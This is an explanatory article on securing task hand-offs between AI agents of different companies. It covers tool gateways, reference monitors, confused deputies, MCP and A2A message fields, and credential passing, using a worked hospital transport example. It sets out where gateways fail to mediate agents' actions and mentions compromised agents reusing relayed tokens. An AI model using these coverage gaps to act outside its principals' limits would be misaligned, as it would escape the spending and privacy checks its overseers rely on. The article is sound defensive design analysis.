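# Delegation Between AI Agents and the Limits of a Tool Gateway

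## Tool gateways and the tasks that agents hand to each other

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is anything the program can call by name, with some inputs, to get a result, such as a search function, a calendar, a patient database or a payment service. Because the model picks each action as it works, nobody can be sure beforehand what the agent will do, so an organisation that lets agents spend money or handle records has good reason to put a check outside the model. A tool gateway is one such check. It sits between an agent and its tools and allows, refuses or records each call.

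Agents also hand work to other agents, including agents that other companies run. The second agent then acts with its own tools and permissions, and the first organisation's gateway handles none of its calls. Security researchers and protocol designers have proposed ways to make identity, spending limits, data rules, approvals and records follow the work across company boundaries.

### One call through a gateway

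Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book journeys for patients. The hospital lets it spend at most €200 per trip and forbids it to disclose a diagnosis. A nurse asks the agent to get a patient home, and its model chooses an €85 taxi. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured text that contains the name of a booking tool and its inputs (pick-up point, destination, time and price). The agent's program sends the call to the gateway, the only tool address in its configuration.

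The gateway then has to establish who is calling. Usually the agent presents an access token, a short-lived credential that specifies what its holder may do. The hospital's identity service issues and signs the token, which lets the gateway detect forgery or alteration. A typical token lists the party it represents, the kinds of action it permits, an expiry time, and the service that should accept it, which engineers call its audience. Restricting the audience makes a token less useful to anyone who steals or reuses it. In a practitioner's blog post, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, Trent (2026) notes that the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for tool calls, treats it as bad practice for a gateway to forward the caller's token unchanged to the tool behind it, since the token was issued for the gateway. He adds that the designers of OAuth, the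 common standard for such tokens, had a single party in mind. The taxi booking involves two parties, the nurse and the agent.

The gateway then makes the policy decision by comparing the call with the hospital's rules. It finds €85 under the limit and allows the call. A return taxi at the same price brings the trip to €170, which is still under the limit. An extra €60 for waiting time would make €230, so the gateway refuses. It has to keep a running total for the trip to do this, because no single call breaks the rule. A careful gateway also refuses anything that no rule permits. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, recommended this default because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access lets the request through and may go unnoticed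 in normal use.

A separate policy server may make the decision, but the gateway enforces it, which makes the gateway the policy enforcement point. It either forwards the call, often with a credential for the taxi firm that the agent itself never holds, or returns an error. It then logs the time, caller, tool, inputs and outcome. The log is useful after the fact but is a poor substitute for refusing a call. Saltzer and Schroeder considered designs that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it, and observed that computer systems rarely used them, because discovery is hard to guarantee once an attacker has broken the security and can erase the traces.

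### The reference monitor, and what it takes for granted

The design is some fifty years older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks and cleared staff could keep outsiders away, but the panel worried about a legitimate user who writes a program to reach other people's data. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a table with programs and users down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

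The panel required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test with assurance that nothing has been missed. Anderson showed how demanding this is with GCOS III, an operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system switched that check off while it performed input and output for the user, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The report also concludes, in a point that applies directly to delegation, that any programs exempt from the check count as part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.

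Saltzer and Schroeder state the second requirement as a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to language-model agents. In its AgentSandbox design, a fresh agent handles each task and a firewall examines every message between that agent and outside services. The threat model assumes that the defender fully controls the user's own agent and that an adversary may control the outside agents and tools. The firewall therefore checks what goes out and what comes back, but it cannot control what an outside agent does in between.

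Both ideas work only if the agent has no other way to act, a condition that is easy to forget once the gateway is running. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard posted at it. The guard is effective only if nobody can get past the wall another way. Anderson set the same condition for a database query system, which he thought could be secure on the machines of 1972 if its users had access only to the query system and could not write their own programs. The hospital's gateway likewise offers little protection if the booking agent can also open a web browser and pay with a saved card.

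Recent work with much stronger guarantees still depends on the agent having no way to act except through the gateway. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof checks. In the paper's running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of €2,000 and a passport that may be sent only to the consulate. The paper proves that these limits hold even when the agent is malicious, because the agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. The guarantee does not cover an agent that a company runs on its own servers with its own tools.

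### Trust domains and confused deputies

A trust domain is a set of systems run under one authority that issues and accepts the same identities. The hospital is one, since its identity service issues tokens to staff and agents and its gateway accepts them. A transport firm is another, and it accepts a hospital token only if the two have agreed that it should. Anderson already distrusted connections of this kind. He wrote that in the networks of 1972, each computer accepted messages from another as valid on the "questionable basis" that the other was secure, so a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network. The panel recommended more research and left networks out of its main plan.

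The rule about unchecked programs looks worse when the program is in another domain. If the hospital's gateway does not check the transport firm's agent, the hospital's limits depend partly on that agent. The hospital cannot test or change it, and a large language model is far too large to analyse completely.

Even an honest and well-built program in another domain can do damage if it acts on one party's request with another party's rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this failure and described a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Operators had installed a compiler in a system directory and given it the right to write files there so that it could collect usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed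 the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could not refuse all files in that directory, since some users had legitimate business there, and a ban on the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct until the operators gave the compiler extra rights. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own right to the directory and the rights of whoever ran it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred to have the user identify a file and hand over the right to write to it together, so that the compiler never fell back on its own authority. A confused deputy is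 a program that somebody leads to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. A user can do this with an ordinary request, without breaking into anything.

### MCP and A2A

Agents use MCP to call named tools on a server, and a second open protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), to find other agents, send them tasks and get results back. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Block, Anthropic, OpenAI and others launched that month. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation (2025) that June. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported on 17 August 2026 that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation as well, and the foundation announced the move the same day in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The protocol's maintainers confirmed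 the acceptance on 27 August in A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). One foundation now hosts both protocols, but as Trent remarks, a shared message format does not settle whose identity is sent with a request.

MCP and A2A differ in how much a gateway can see. An MCP call names the action, so a gateway can compare it with a rule. With A2A, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a document that lists its skills, its address and how callers must authenticate, and other agents use the card to send it tasks. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the central design choice opaque execution, meaning that an agent need not expose its plans, tools or prompts to the agent that asks for the work. Companies like this because they can cooperate without showing each other their internals. The paper adds that this opacity makes it harder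 to verify what happened and to assign liability, and that production use will need better audit trails than the protocol alone guarantees.

Agents from different companies already hand tasks to each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in the success of the A2A protocol, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to integrate with such assistants.

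### The €340 journey

Suppose the booking agent at the invented hospital has no taxi tool for a patient who needs a special vehicle. It sends a transport firm's agent a task over A2A to arrange the journey. The transport firm's agent finds a vehicle and asks a payment provider's agent to charge the hospital's account. The provider has a standing right to debit up to €5,000 from that account, and the €340 charge goes through.

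The sequence from the nurse through the three agents to the debit is a delegation chain, and each hand-over between agents is a hop. In the first hop, the booking agent is the delegating agent and the transport firm's agent is the receiving agent. In the second, the transport firm's agent is the delegating agent. The chain involves three trust domains, and nobody in them has to have acted dishonestly. For example, the firm may have had only one suitable vehicle free that morning, at €340.

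The hospital's gateway would have refused this payment if the booking agent had tried to make it through a payment tool. Instead, the agent sent a request to arrange a journey, which no rule forbade. The gateway mediated every call the booking agent made, but not every access to the hospital's account, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle requires. The provider's own check also worked, since €340 is well under €5,000. But the provider's agent used its debit right at the request of a transport firm that had no right to the hospital's money, which puts the agent in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. A receiving agent could be designed to use different credentials.

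No system both knew the price and had to apply the hospital's €200 limit. The hospital's gateway had the limit, but there was no price yet. The transport firm's agent knew the price but had no duty to apply the limit, even if the booking agent had mentioned it in the task. As Ciliberto and colleagues observe of instructions and agreements generally, text alone cannot make an agent comply. The payment provider knew the price but had a different limit. The hospital's gateway would have refused this payment if it had known the price, so the question is where anyone could have applied the rule.

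The hospital could have set a smaller debit right, in line with the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user gets only the authority the job requires. A cap of €200 per debit would have stopped this charge. But it would also stop every proper debit above €200 that the provider makes for the hospital, and it would miss the same fare split into two debits of €170, because the intended limit applies to a trip and the provider doesn't know which debits belong to which trip. No debit limit would protect the diagnosis either. The booking agent could disclose it in its first message, which the hospital's gateway does handle, or pass on a necessary detail of the patient's care from which the transport firm's agent, or the next agent along, could infer it.

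## What the Agent2Agent protocol sends, and what a gateway can read in it

The €340 journey began with one message from the hospital's booking agent to the transport firm's agent, and the hospital's gateway could have read all of it. Whether reading it helps depends on what A2A puts into a message and what the other side has to report afterwards. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates version 1.0 of the protocol to March 2026. By April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 organisations that supported the standard. That press release's count gives little idea of how much work agents hand over using the protocol.

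### Finding the agent and calling it

The booking agent first needs the transport firm's Agent Card, which the firm can publish at a standard path on its own web domain. A2A also allows other ways to find an agent, according to AGNTCY's August 2026 analysis, *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*. AGNTCY is an open project that develops identity and discovery software for agents.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the fields in version 1.0, sets out what a card must contain: the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it takes requests, its optional capabilities, the media types it accepts and returns (such as plain text or PDF), and a list of skills. Each skill has an id, a name, a description and some tags, and may include sample requests. The transport firm might list one skill for patient journeys and another for couriers. Google Cloud describes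 skills as "largely a descriptive concept", a set of behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. A skill is therefore more a description of what the agent offers than a function that a program can call, and nothing in the card confines the agent to the skills it lists.

The card has no field for the tools that the agent uses, the other agents it delegates to or the money it can spend. Its security fields cover only the credentials a caller must present. An agent may also keep a fuller card for authenticated callers, with skills that the public one omits, so a hospital that writes its rules from the public card may miss some skills. The firm can sign its card, which lets a client check the domain it came from.

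Each address on the card comes with a protocol binding, which is the format for requests. A2A officially supports JSON-RPC (a convention for calling a named method using short structured text), gRPC (a compact binary format) and plain HTTP with JSON. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client takes the first entry on the card that it can use and stops if none fits. It must also state version 1.0 in a header on every request, since a missing header means version 0.3. The Agentic AI Foundation lists new method names in 1.0, such as `SendMessage` in place of `message/send`, and the parts of a message also have a new layout. A gateway that recognises hand-overs by one method name in one format will therefore miss some of them, or block them if it refuses any request it cannot identify.

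The card also declares how callers must authenticate. The firm can ask for an API key (a fixed secret string), a standard HTTP credential such as a bearer token, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a sign-in layer on top of OAuth) or mutual TLS, in which both machines present certificates. The booking agent normally puts its credential in an HTTP header, apart from the message itself, according to the A2A Project's *Key Concepts*. With JSON-RPC, the hospital's message could then look like this:

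```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-7041",
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "parts": [
        {
          "text": "Please arrange a wheelchair-accessible vehicle for one patient, from the north entrance to 12 Mill Lane at 11:30 today. Please keep the cost under €200."
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

`ROLE_USER` means only that the message went from client to server, not that a person wrote it. The nurse appears nowhere in the message. Two sentences of prose describe the work (a wheelchair, a time, two places and a spending limit), and the method would still be `SendMessage` if the agent were ordering a courier or cancelling a bed.

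A part can hold text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data whose layout the protocol doesn't specify. A link contains only the file's address, so the gateway would have to fetch the file to check what the booking agent is passing on.

### What the firm sends back

The transport firm's agent may answer a simple request with a message. For anything longer, it opens a task, which the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines as the protocol's basic unit of work. The firm's agent generates the task's id, and the booking agent cannot choose one. A second identifier, the context id, groups related tasks and messages, so next week's return trip can belong to the same conversation as today's trip.

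A task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause because the agent needs more input or authorisation. According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, when a request is ambiguous, the agent is meant to pause the task and ask for clarification. If the booking agent had left out the address, for instance, the firm's agent would put the task into the input-required state and attach a question.

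Unless the booking agent asks otherwise, its call does not return until the task has ended or paused. The specification's general description of the operation requires an immediate return, but its detailed rule and Google Cloud's reference both make waiting the default. In the hospital's case, after the gateway forwards the message, the next thing it handles may be a completed task, with the vehicle already booked and the money spent.

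The booking agent can instead ask for an immediate return and then follow the task. It can poll for the current state, hold open a connection that streams updates, or register an address to which the firm's agent sends notifications. These notifications travel towards the hospital, so a gateway that handles only outgoing traffic would miss them. An update contains a state, a time and sometimes a message. The specification warns clients not to rely on these messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some, and the receiving agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. Even a complete history would have no entries for the firm's tool calls, because it contains only messages.

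The result arrives as one or more artifacts, the protocol's name for outputs. An artifact has an id and at least one part, and may have a name and a description. It has no field for cost. The hospital might receive the text "Wheelchair vehicle confirmed for 11:30, €340, paid". Its gateway could then compare the price with the €200 limit, but only after the payment. The firm could also leave out the price and still comply with the protocol.

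When the transport firm's agent hands the payment to the provider's agent, the provider's agent generates a new task id, and the specification does not require the firm to pass that id back to the hospital. If the firm does not, the hospital's log holds the task id for the journey but not the one for the payment.

### Opaque execution

A2A's designers left all this out deliberately. The specification lists opaque execution among its guiding principles, so an agent can take on work without revealing its reasoning, plans or tools. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, written before version 1.0, adds that agents typically do not share memory or direct access to resources either.

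Opacity protects the transport firm's supplier list, its prices, the prompts that steer its agent and the passwords to its booking systems. It also lets the hospital's agent ask for a vehicle without opening the patient's record to the firm, and a compromised transport agent gets no direct route into the hospital's tools. Opacity makes cooperation practical too, since neither side has to know which model or software the other uses.

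Under the same principle, the hospital cannot see from the protocol how the firm carries out the work. It cannot tell whether the firm's agent compared three vehicles or took the first, whether it hired another company, what it told that company about the patient, or whose account it used to pay. It also cannot tell whether the agent looked up an answer or its model made it up.

The project does not consider this unusual. *Enterprise-Ready Features* treats a remote agent as an ordinary web application, whose internals are also hidden from its clients. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a hospital that phones a taxi company cannot see into its dispatch room. But a conventional booking service offers a fixed set of operations, and the client's programmer can read what each one does and what it costs before writing the call. The transport firm's agent decides how to meet each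 request as it arrives, possibly in a different way each time. The hospital therefore knows less about the possible effects and has more reason to want to see what happened.

Opacity is optional, since the protocol neither requires agents to share their plans nor forbids it. The firm could return a list of every tool call as an artifact, and a hospital with enough bargaining power might make this a condition of the contract. The hospital would still have only the firm's own account of the conduct it wants to check.

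### An MCP tool call beside an A2A message

Comparing the message above with the earlier €85 taxi, which the booking agent ordered through its own tool, is the easiest way to see the contrast with MCP.

| What a gateway looks for | MCP tool call | A2A message |
|---|---|---|
| Method | `tools/call` | `SendMessage`, whatever the work is |
| Operation | `name`, here `book_taxi` | No field |
| Inputs | `arguments`, with a labelled value for each input, such as a price of 85 | `parts`, each with text, a file, a link or free-form data |
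| Permitted form of the inputs | A schema that the server publishes for each tool | Media types on the Agent Card |
| Caller | Credential in the HTTP header | Credential in the HTTP header; `role` separates only client from server |
| Piece of work | A request number; an optional extension adds a lasting task id | `messageId`, plus `taskId` and `contextId` for follow-ups |
| Reply | The tool's result | A task with its state and artifacts, or a message |

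The kind of rule a gateway can apply depends on the second row. Software that controls tools usually attaches rules to tool names. AGNTCY's policy system does this, for example with a rule for a tool called `gmail_find_email`. AGNTCY argues that the method fails between agents because an A2A request contains no tool name. The receiving agent has to infer the operation from the content of the parts.

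AGNTCY has an interest in this conclusion because it is designing a remedy, but the specification and Google Cloud's reference support it. Both list the same eight message fields and six task fields as AGNTCY, and none of them specifies a skill or an operation. AGNTCY's list leaves out the outer request that carries the message. That request has four fields: the message, settings such as accepted media types and whether to wait for the result, free-form metadata, and an optional routing string called `tenant`. None of these specifies an operation either.

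The routing string offers a partial workaround. It lets several agents share one address, and the server decides what its values mean. If the transport firm ran separate agents for patient journeys and couriers, the hospital's gateway could use the destination as a rough stand-in for the operation. But the hospital would depend on the firm to organise its agents this way, and would have to trust that the agent for patient journeys did nothing else. Two companies could also agree to put an operation's name in the free-form metadata, and AGNTCY proposes a standard extension for this.

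The missing skill name also causes a problem for the receiving agent. A card can require a particular permission for a single skill, so that any known caller may ask for a quotation but only some may book. AGNTCY quotes the specification as allowing an agent to base its authorisation on the "specific skills requested". But the request doesn't name a skill, so the firm's agent has to infer it from the text before it can apply the right permission. If it uses a language model for this, the model's misreadings become access control errors.

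AGNTCY also argues that the hop between the two agents in its worked example "enforces nothing" today. That is fair for rules about operations, but a gateway can enforce other rules. The hospital's gateway can refuse to contact an agent that is not on an approved list, or hold back a message that contains a patient's record number. The protocol also requires the receiving agent to check that a caller may access a task before returning it, though none of these checks would have caught the €340.

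Free text has advantages that explain why the designers accepted its drawbacks. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* presents A2A as a way for agents to have more dynamic exchanges than calls to a discrete function. A booking agent can ask for a vehicle with room for a wheelchair, an oxygen bottle and a relative, even if nobody at the transport firm wrote a function with those inputs. A named operation isn't always clear, either. An MCP tool that sends an email has a name and a recipient field, but the email's body is prose, and a gateway has to search it for a diagnosis just as it would search an A2A part.

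### Which events reach the hospital's gateway

The table follows the €340 journey in order. It assumes that all of the booking agent's A2A traffic, including replies and notifications, passes through the hospital's gateway, and that the firm reports the price.

| Event | Hospital's gateway | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse asks the booking agent to get the patient home | Never sees it | The request goes straight to the agent |
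| The booking agent fetches the transport firm's Agent Card | Sees it | Skills, addresses, authentication requirements |
| The booking agent sends its message | Sees it | Destination, credential and text |
| The firm's agent works out what the text asks for | Never sees it | |
| The firm's agent searches for a free vehicle | Never sees it | |
| The firm's agent chooses the €340 vehicle | Sees only the result | The price in the artifact |
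| The firm's agent sends a task to the payment provider's agent | Never sees it | |
| The provider compares €340 with its €5,000 limit | Never sees it | |
| The provider debits the hospital's account | Sees only the result | The word "paid" in the artifact |
| The firm's agent updates the state of the task | Sees it | A state, a time and perhaps a message |
| The firm's agent returns the artifact | Sees it | Whatever the firm put in it |
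| The firm gives the patient's address to a driver | Never sees it | |

Only the agent card and the message pass through the gateway before the payment. To block the journey then, the gateway would have to refuse a polite and accurate request that already mentions the €200 limit. Once the price is available, the gateway can raise an alarm but cannot prevent the debit.

For the two events marked "sees only the result", the gateway's record depends on what the firm reports. If the firm's agent reported €180 by mistake, the gateway would record €180, and the hospital would find the error on its bank statement. A gateway at the transport firm could read the search for a vehicle and the message to the payment provider in full, but it would not have the hospital's rules unless somebody had sent them.

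### Remote agents presented as tools

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools. Some frameworks present a remote agent to the model as one more tool. They do this because a model already chooses its actions from a list of tools, each with a name and a description, and an Agent Card supplies both. The framework can therefore add an entry such as `ask_transport_agent`, with a single text input. When the model calls it, wrapper code in the framework sends the text as an A2A message, waits for the task to finish and returns the artifact as the tool's result. This arrangement fits A2A's default, which is to wait for the task, and the developer needs no separate mechanism for handing over work.

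The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* describes its aim as letting agents collaborate "as agents, not just as tools." For a hospital that already has a tool gateway, wrapping an agent as a tool is still attractive because existing rules apply to it immediately. The gateway can decide which staff may use `ask_transport_agent`, limit daily calls, restrict the length of the text and search it for forbidden details.

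Those rules control the sending of a request but not its consequences. `book_taxi` takes a price as an input, which the gateway can add to the trip's total, but `ask_transport_agent` takes only text, so the total stays at zero however much the firm spends. In practice, a rule that allows the call gives permission to ask for anything the firm's agent is willing to do. What the rule permits can also change without anyone at the hospital editing it, because the firm can add skills, change its model or hire a new subcontractor while the tool keeps its name.

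A rule also covers only the traffic that reaches it, so it matters where the wrapper runs. If the wrapper runs inside the agent's own program and contacts the transport firm directly, the hand-over bypasses a gateway that handles only MCP calls, and complete mediation fails at the first hop. If the wrapper runs as an MCP server behind the gateway, the gateway receives the tool's name and the text, but the A2A messages, states and notifications pass between the wrapper and the firm, bypassing the gateway. To read those, the hospital also needs a checkpoint on the A2A side of the wrapper.

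A gateway also has to check every message in a task, because later messages can disclose information that the first did not. Suppose the firm's agent pauses the task with a question about why the patient cannot travel in an ordinary taxi. The wrapper passes the question to the model as a tool result, and the model replies with a second call under the same task id. The first text mentioned a wheelchair but no diagnosis, and the second may well include the diagnosis. A gateway that approved the hand-over only once, at the start, would miss that disclosure.

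The hospital could write a stricter wrapper with separate inputs for the pick-up point, the destination and the highest acceptable price. Its gateway could then refuse any request with a maximum above €200, which would constrain the booking agent. But the wrapper would still have to send that figure as text or free-form data, and the firm's agent could ignore it as easily as the €200 in the message above.

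## Whose credentials the receiving agent uses

The receiving agent can easily ignore the €200 limit in the hospital's message because the message describes a job but doesn't grant the rights to do it. To do the job, the agent calls other services and presents a credential to each. A service can apply only the limits that are written in that credential or that it can look up from it.

At the end of the €340 journey, the payment provider's agent has accepted a task from the transport firm's agent and is about to call the provider's payment system, which will debit the hospital's account. The agent could present its own credential, the nurse's token, or a new token for this debit alone.

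### Three credentials for one debit

In the example so far, the provider's agent uses the same permanent (standing) credentials whoever requests the task. The payment system receives an amount and proof that the call comes from the provider's agent, so it applies the provider's €5,000 limit and pays. Nothing in the call identifies the nurse, the booking agent or the transport firm, so none of their limits can apply, and the payment log names only the provider's agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the same weakness in static API keys, which cannot tie a call to a task, a human sponsor or a chain of agents. Anyone who has the key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from someone who has stolen the key.

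Standing credentials have a proper use. The transport firm's agent must reserve a vehicle in the firm's dispatch system, where neither the nurse nor the hospital has an account. The firm is entitled to decide who gets its vehicles. Standing credentials become a problem when an agent uses them to act on another party's property, as the provider's agent does with the hospital's money.

If each agent passed the nurse's access token along unchanged, the payment system would receive a call that looked as if she had made it herself, and only her limits would apply. If the hospital let senior nurses approve transport up to €1,000, the €340 debit would go through despite the booking agent's €200 limit, because the token doesn't identify the booking agent. The log would attribute the debit to the nurse, although she had asked only for a patient to get home.

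Under this arrangement, no agent can use the token to exceed the nurse's permissions, but every agent in the chain has all of those permissions at any service that accepts the token, until it expires. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Agentic AI* that a compromised agent in the middle can reuse a relayed credential elsewhere in the chain unless something ties the credential to its sender or restricts its reuse. Between companies, the method should usually fail, because a token names its audience, the services meant to accept it. It works only if the hospital issued the token for several companies or if a service doesn't check the audience.

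The provider's agent could instead obtain a new token for this one debit, for example through token exchange, a standard way to trade one token for another. An issuer that the payment system trusts would issue it, specifying the account, a ceiling, an expiry time a few minutes away, and the names of the nurse and the agents acting for her. The ceiling should be the lowest limit of any party behind the request. Here the nurse's limit is €1,000, the booking agent's is €200 and the provider's is €5,000, so the token allows €200 and the payment system refuses the €340 debit.

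However, a new token restricts an agent only as far as its contents do. As Surapani and colleagues note, an ordinary OAuth scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient, the task or the chain of agents behind the call. A token with a general scope for payments would expire sooner than a standing credential but would permit the same debit. Somebody also has to turn the nurse's request into limits, and according to the review, a manipulated prompt can lead to a request for broader authority than the user intended.

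| Credential that the provider's agent presents | Whom the payment system can identify | Limit on the €340 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own standing credential | The provider's agent | The provider's €5,000 | Paid |
| The nurse's token, unchanged | The nurse | The nurse's €1,000 | Paid, if the system accepts the token |
| A new token for this debit | Whoever the issuer names, ideally the nurse and every agent | The token's €200 | Refused, if the system checks the amount |

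A chain can mix these arrangements, and a single hop that falls back on standing credentials is enough to lose the user's identity. The hospital might give the transport firm's agent a limited token, and the firm's agent might then send the provider's agent a plain-text payment request. If the provider's agent uses its own credential, the €5,000 limit applies again. A2A allows this because, according to Lotfi and colleagues, it establishes identity only at the transport layer and does not carry it from hop to hop, so each agent knows only its immediate caller.

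### Permission and authority

The hospital gave its booking agent one small permission and, unintentionally, a much larger power. Researchers who work on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a thing and confer the right to use it, call the first "permission" and the second "authority." In Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) and Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs.

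Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file where a Unix system keeps its user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not. But Bob may send Alice messages, and Alice writes whatever text Bob requests. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without either program breaking a rule, even though no entry in the list of permissions connects Bob with the file.

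In the €340 journey, the transport firm's agent is in Bob's position, the provider's agent is in Alice's, and the hospital's account takes the place of the file. The payment depended on three conditions: the firm's agent may message the provider's agent, the provider's agent may debit the account, and the provider's agent makes the debits that the firm's agent requests. The hospital could change any of these by asking the provider to stop taking tasks from the firm, withdrawing the debit right, or having the provider refuse some requests. Only the last option lets the firm go on collecting ordinary fares.

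Miller and Shapiro remark that it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The booking agent illustrates this. Its permissions are close to minimal, since it has one booking tool and a low spending limit, and an audit of its settings would find little to criticise. But its authority extends to a €340 debit and well beyond that.

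Programs often run with more rights than a job needs because they are given only the names of the things they must use. On Unix, the command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it must run with the user's rights to every file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and hands them to the program, which needs no other rights to copy one into the other. A plain-text A2A message resembles the first command. It contains names, such as a patient's address or an account to charge, but the receiving agent has to get the rights to use them elsewhere, and standing credentials are the easiest source.

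### How far the booking agent can reach

An agent's real reach is its own tools plus whatever each agent it may message will do for it. Each of those agents has a reach of its own, so the definition repeats along the chain. For an agent *a* that may message agents *b* and *c*:

```
reach(a) = tools(a) ∪ will(b, a) ∪ will(c, a)
```

The sign ∪ joins two sets, and will(b, a) is the part of reach(b) that *b* will use at *a*'s request. Each additional agent adds another such term. The term will(b, a) is hard to determine because it depends on how *b* behaves. A cautious first assumption is that every agent does everything it can for anyone who may message it. The calculation then needs only a list of each agent's tools and a list of who may message whom. It starts with the agent's own tools, adds the tools of the agents it may message, then those of the agents they may message, and stops when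 a round adds nothing new.

For the hospital's booking agent, it takes two rounds:

| Round | Agent that comes within reach | Actions it adds | Most that one trip could cost the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The booking agent itself | Order a taxi through the gateway | €200 |
| 1 | The transport firm's agent | Search for and reserve the firm's vehicles, give addresses to drivers, ask for payment | €200 |
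| 2 | The payment provider's agent | Debit the hospital's account, and those of the provider's other customers | €5,000 |

The gateway enforces a limit of €200, but the agent behind it can cause a debit of €5,000. The entire increase happens in the second round, at a company that the booking agent never contacts.

Miller calls a result of this kind a topology-only bound on authority, because it uses only the arrangement of permissions. The bound is safe because it includes everything the agent can bring about, but it is usually too large, and anyone who relied on it alone would reject many acceptable arrangements. In the table, for example, the hospital's booking agent can apparently debit other customers, though the provider would presumably never do that on the hospital's behalf. The agent's exact authority can't be determined, because it depends on everything the programs might do. Miller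 recommends an intermediate bound that accounts for how some of the programs behave. Miller's thesis defined permission and authority only informally, so *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds for a small programming language.

Suppose the firm's dispatch system rejects any fare above €900, and the provider's software charges only the account attached to the journey, with both rules enforced by ordinary code outside any language model. The booking agent can then no longer charge other customers' accounts, and the most that one trip can cost falls from €5,000 to €900. The hospital can use the lower figure only if it is willing to rely on both pieces of software. An instruction in the firm's prompt to keep fares low should not count, because a model may not follow it. The €900 limit applies to each trip,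 so further requests add further fares unless somebody keeps a total.

The calculation is harder on open networks. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can gain access to something only through a program that already has access to it, so two groups with no link between them stay separate. But an agent with web access can find the Agent Card of a stranger's agent and send that agent a task, so the list of agents it may message can grow without anyone granting it access. The hospital's gateway can limit the booking agent to an approved list, but the firm's agent has its own list, and A2A does not require the firm to disclose it.

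For money, the hospital can avoid this problem by starting from the debit rights it has granted, which it can look up in its own files. Any chain that ends in a debit has to pass through somebody with permission to debit, so the most the account can lose is the sum of those rights, however many agents stand between the nurse and the bank. This method does not work for a diagnosis, because everyone who learns it can pass it on.

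### Confused deputies among agents

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise test for Hardy's problem. An agent acts as a confused deputy when, on behalf of an authenticated user, it accesses a resource that it has the right to access but the user does not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent answers, it has used its own rights where it should have used the employee's. If it passed on the employee's token instead, the database would refuse the request.

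Whether the €340 payment passes the test depends on who counts as the user. If the user is the transport firm, which is the caller that the provider's agent can identify, the provider's agent is a confused deputy, because the firm has no right to the hospital's money. If the user is the hospital, where the work began, the payment passes, because the hospital may spend its own money. In that case, the payment fails only if the list of rights gives the hospital's booking agent a right to €200 per trip rather than general access to the account.

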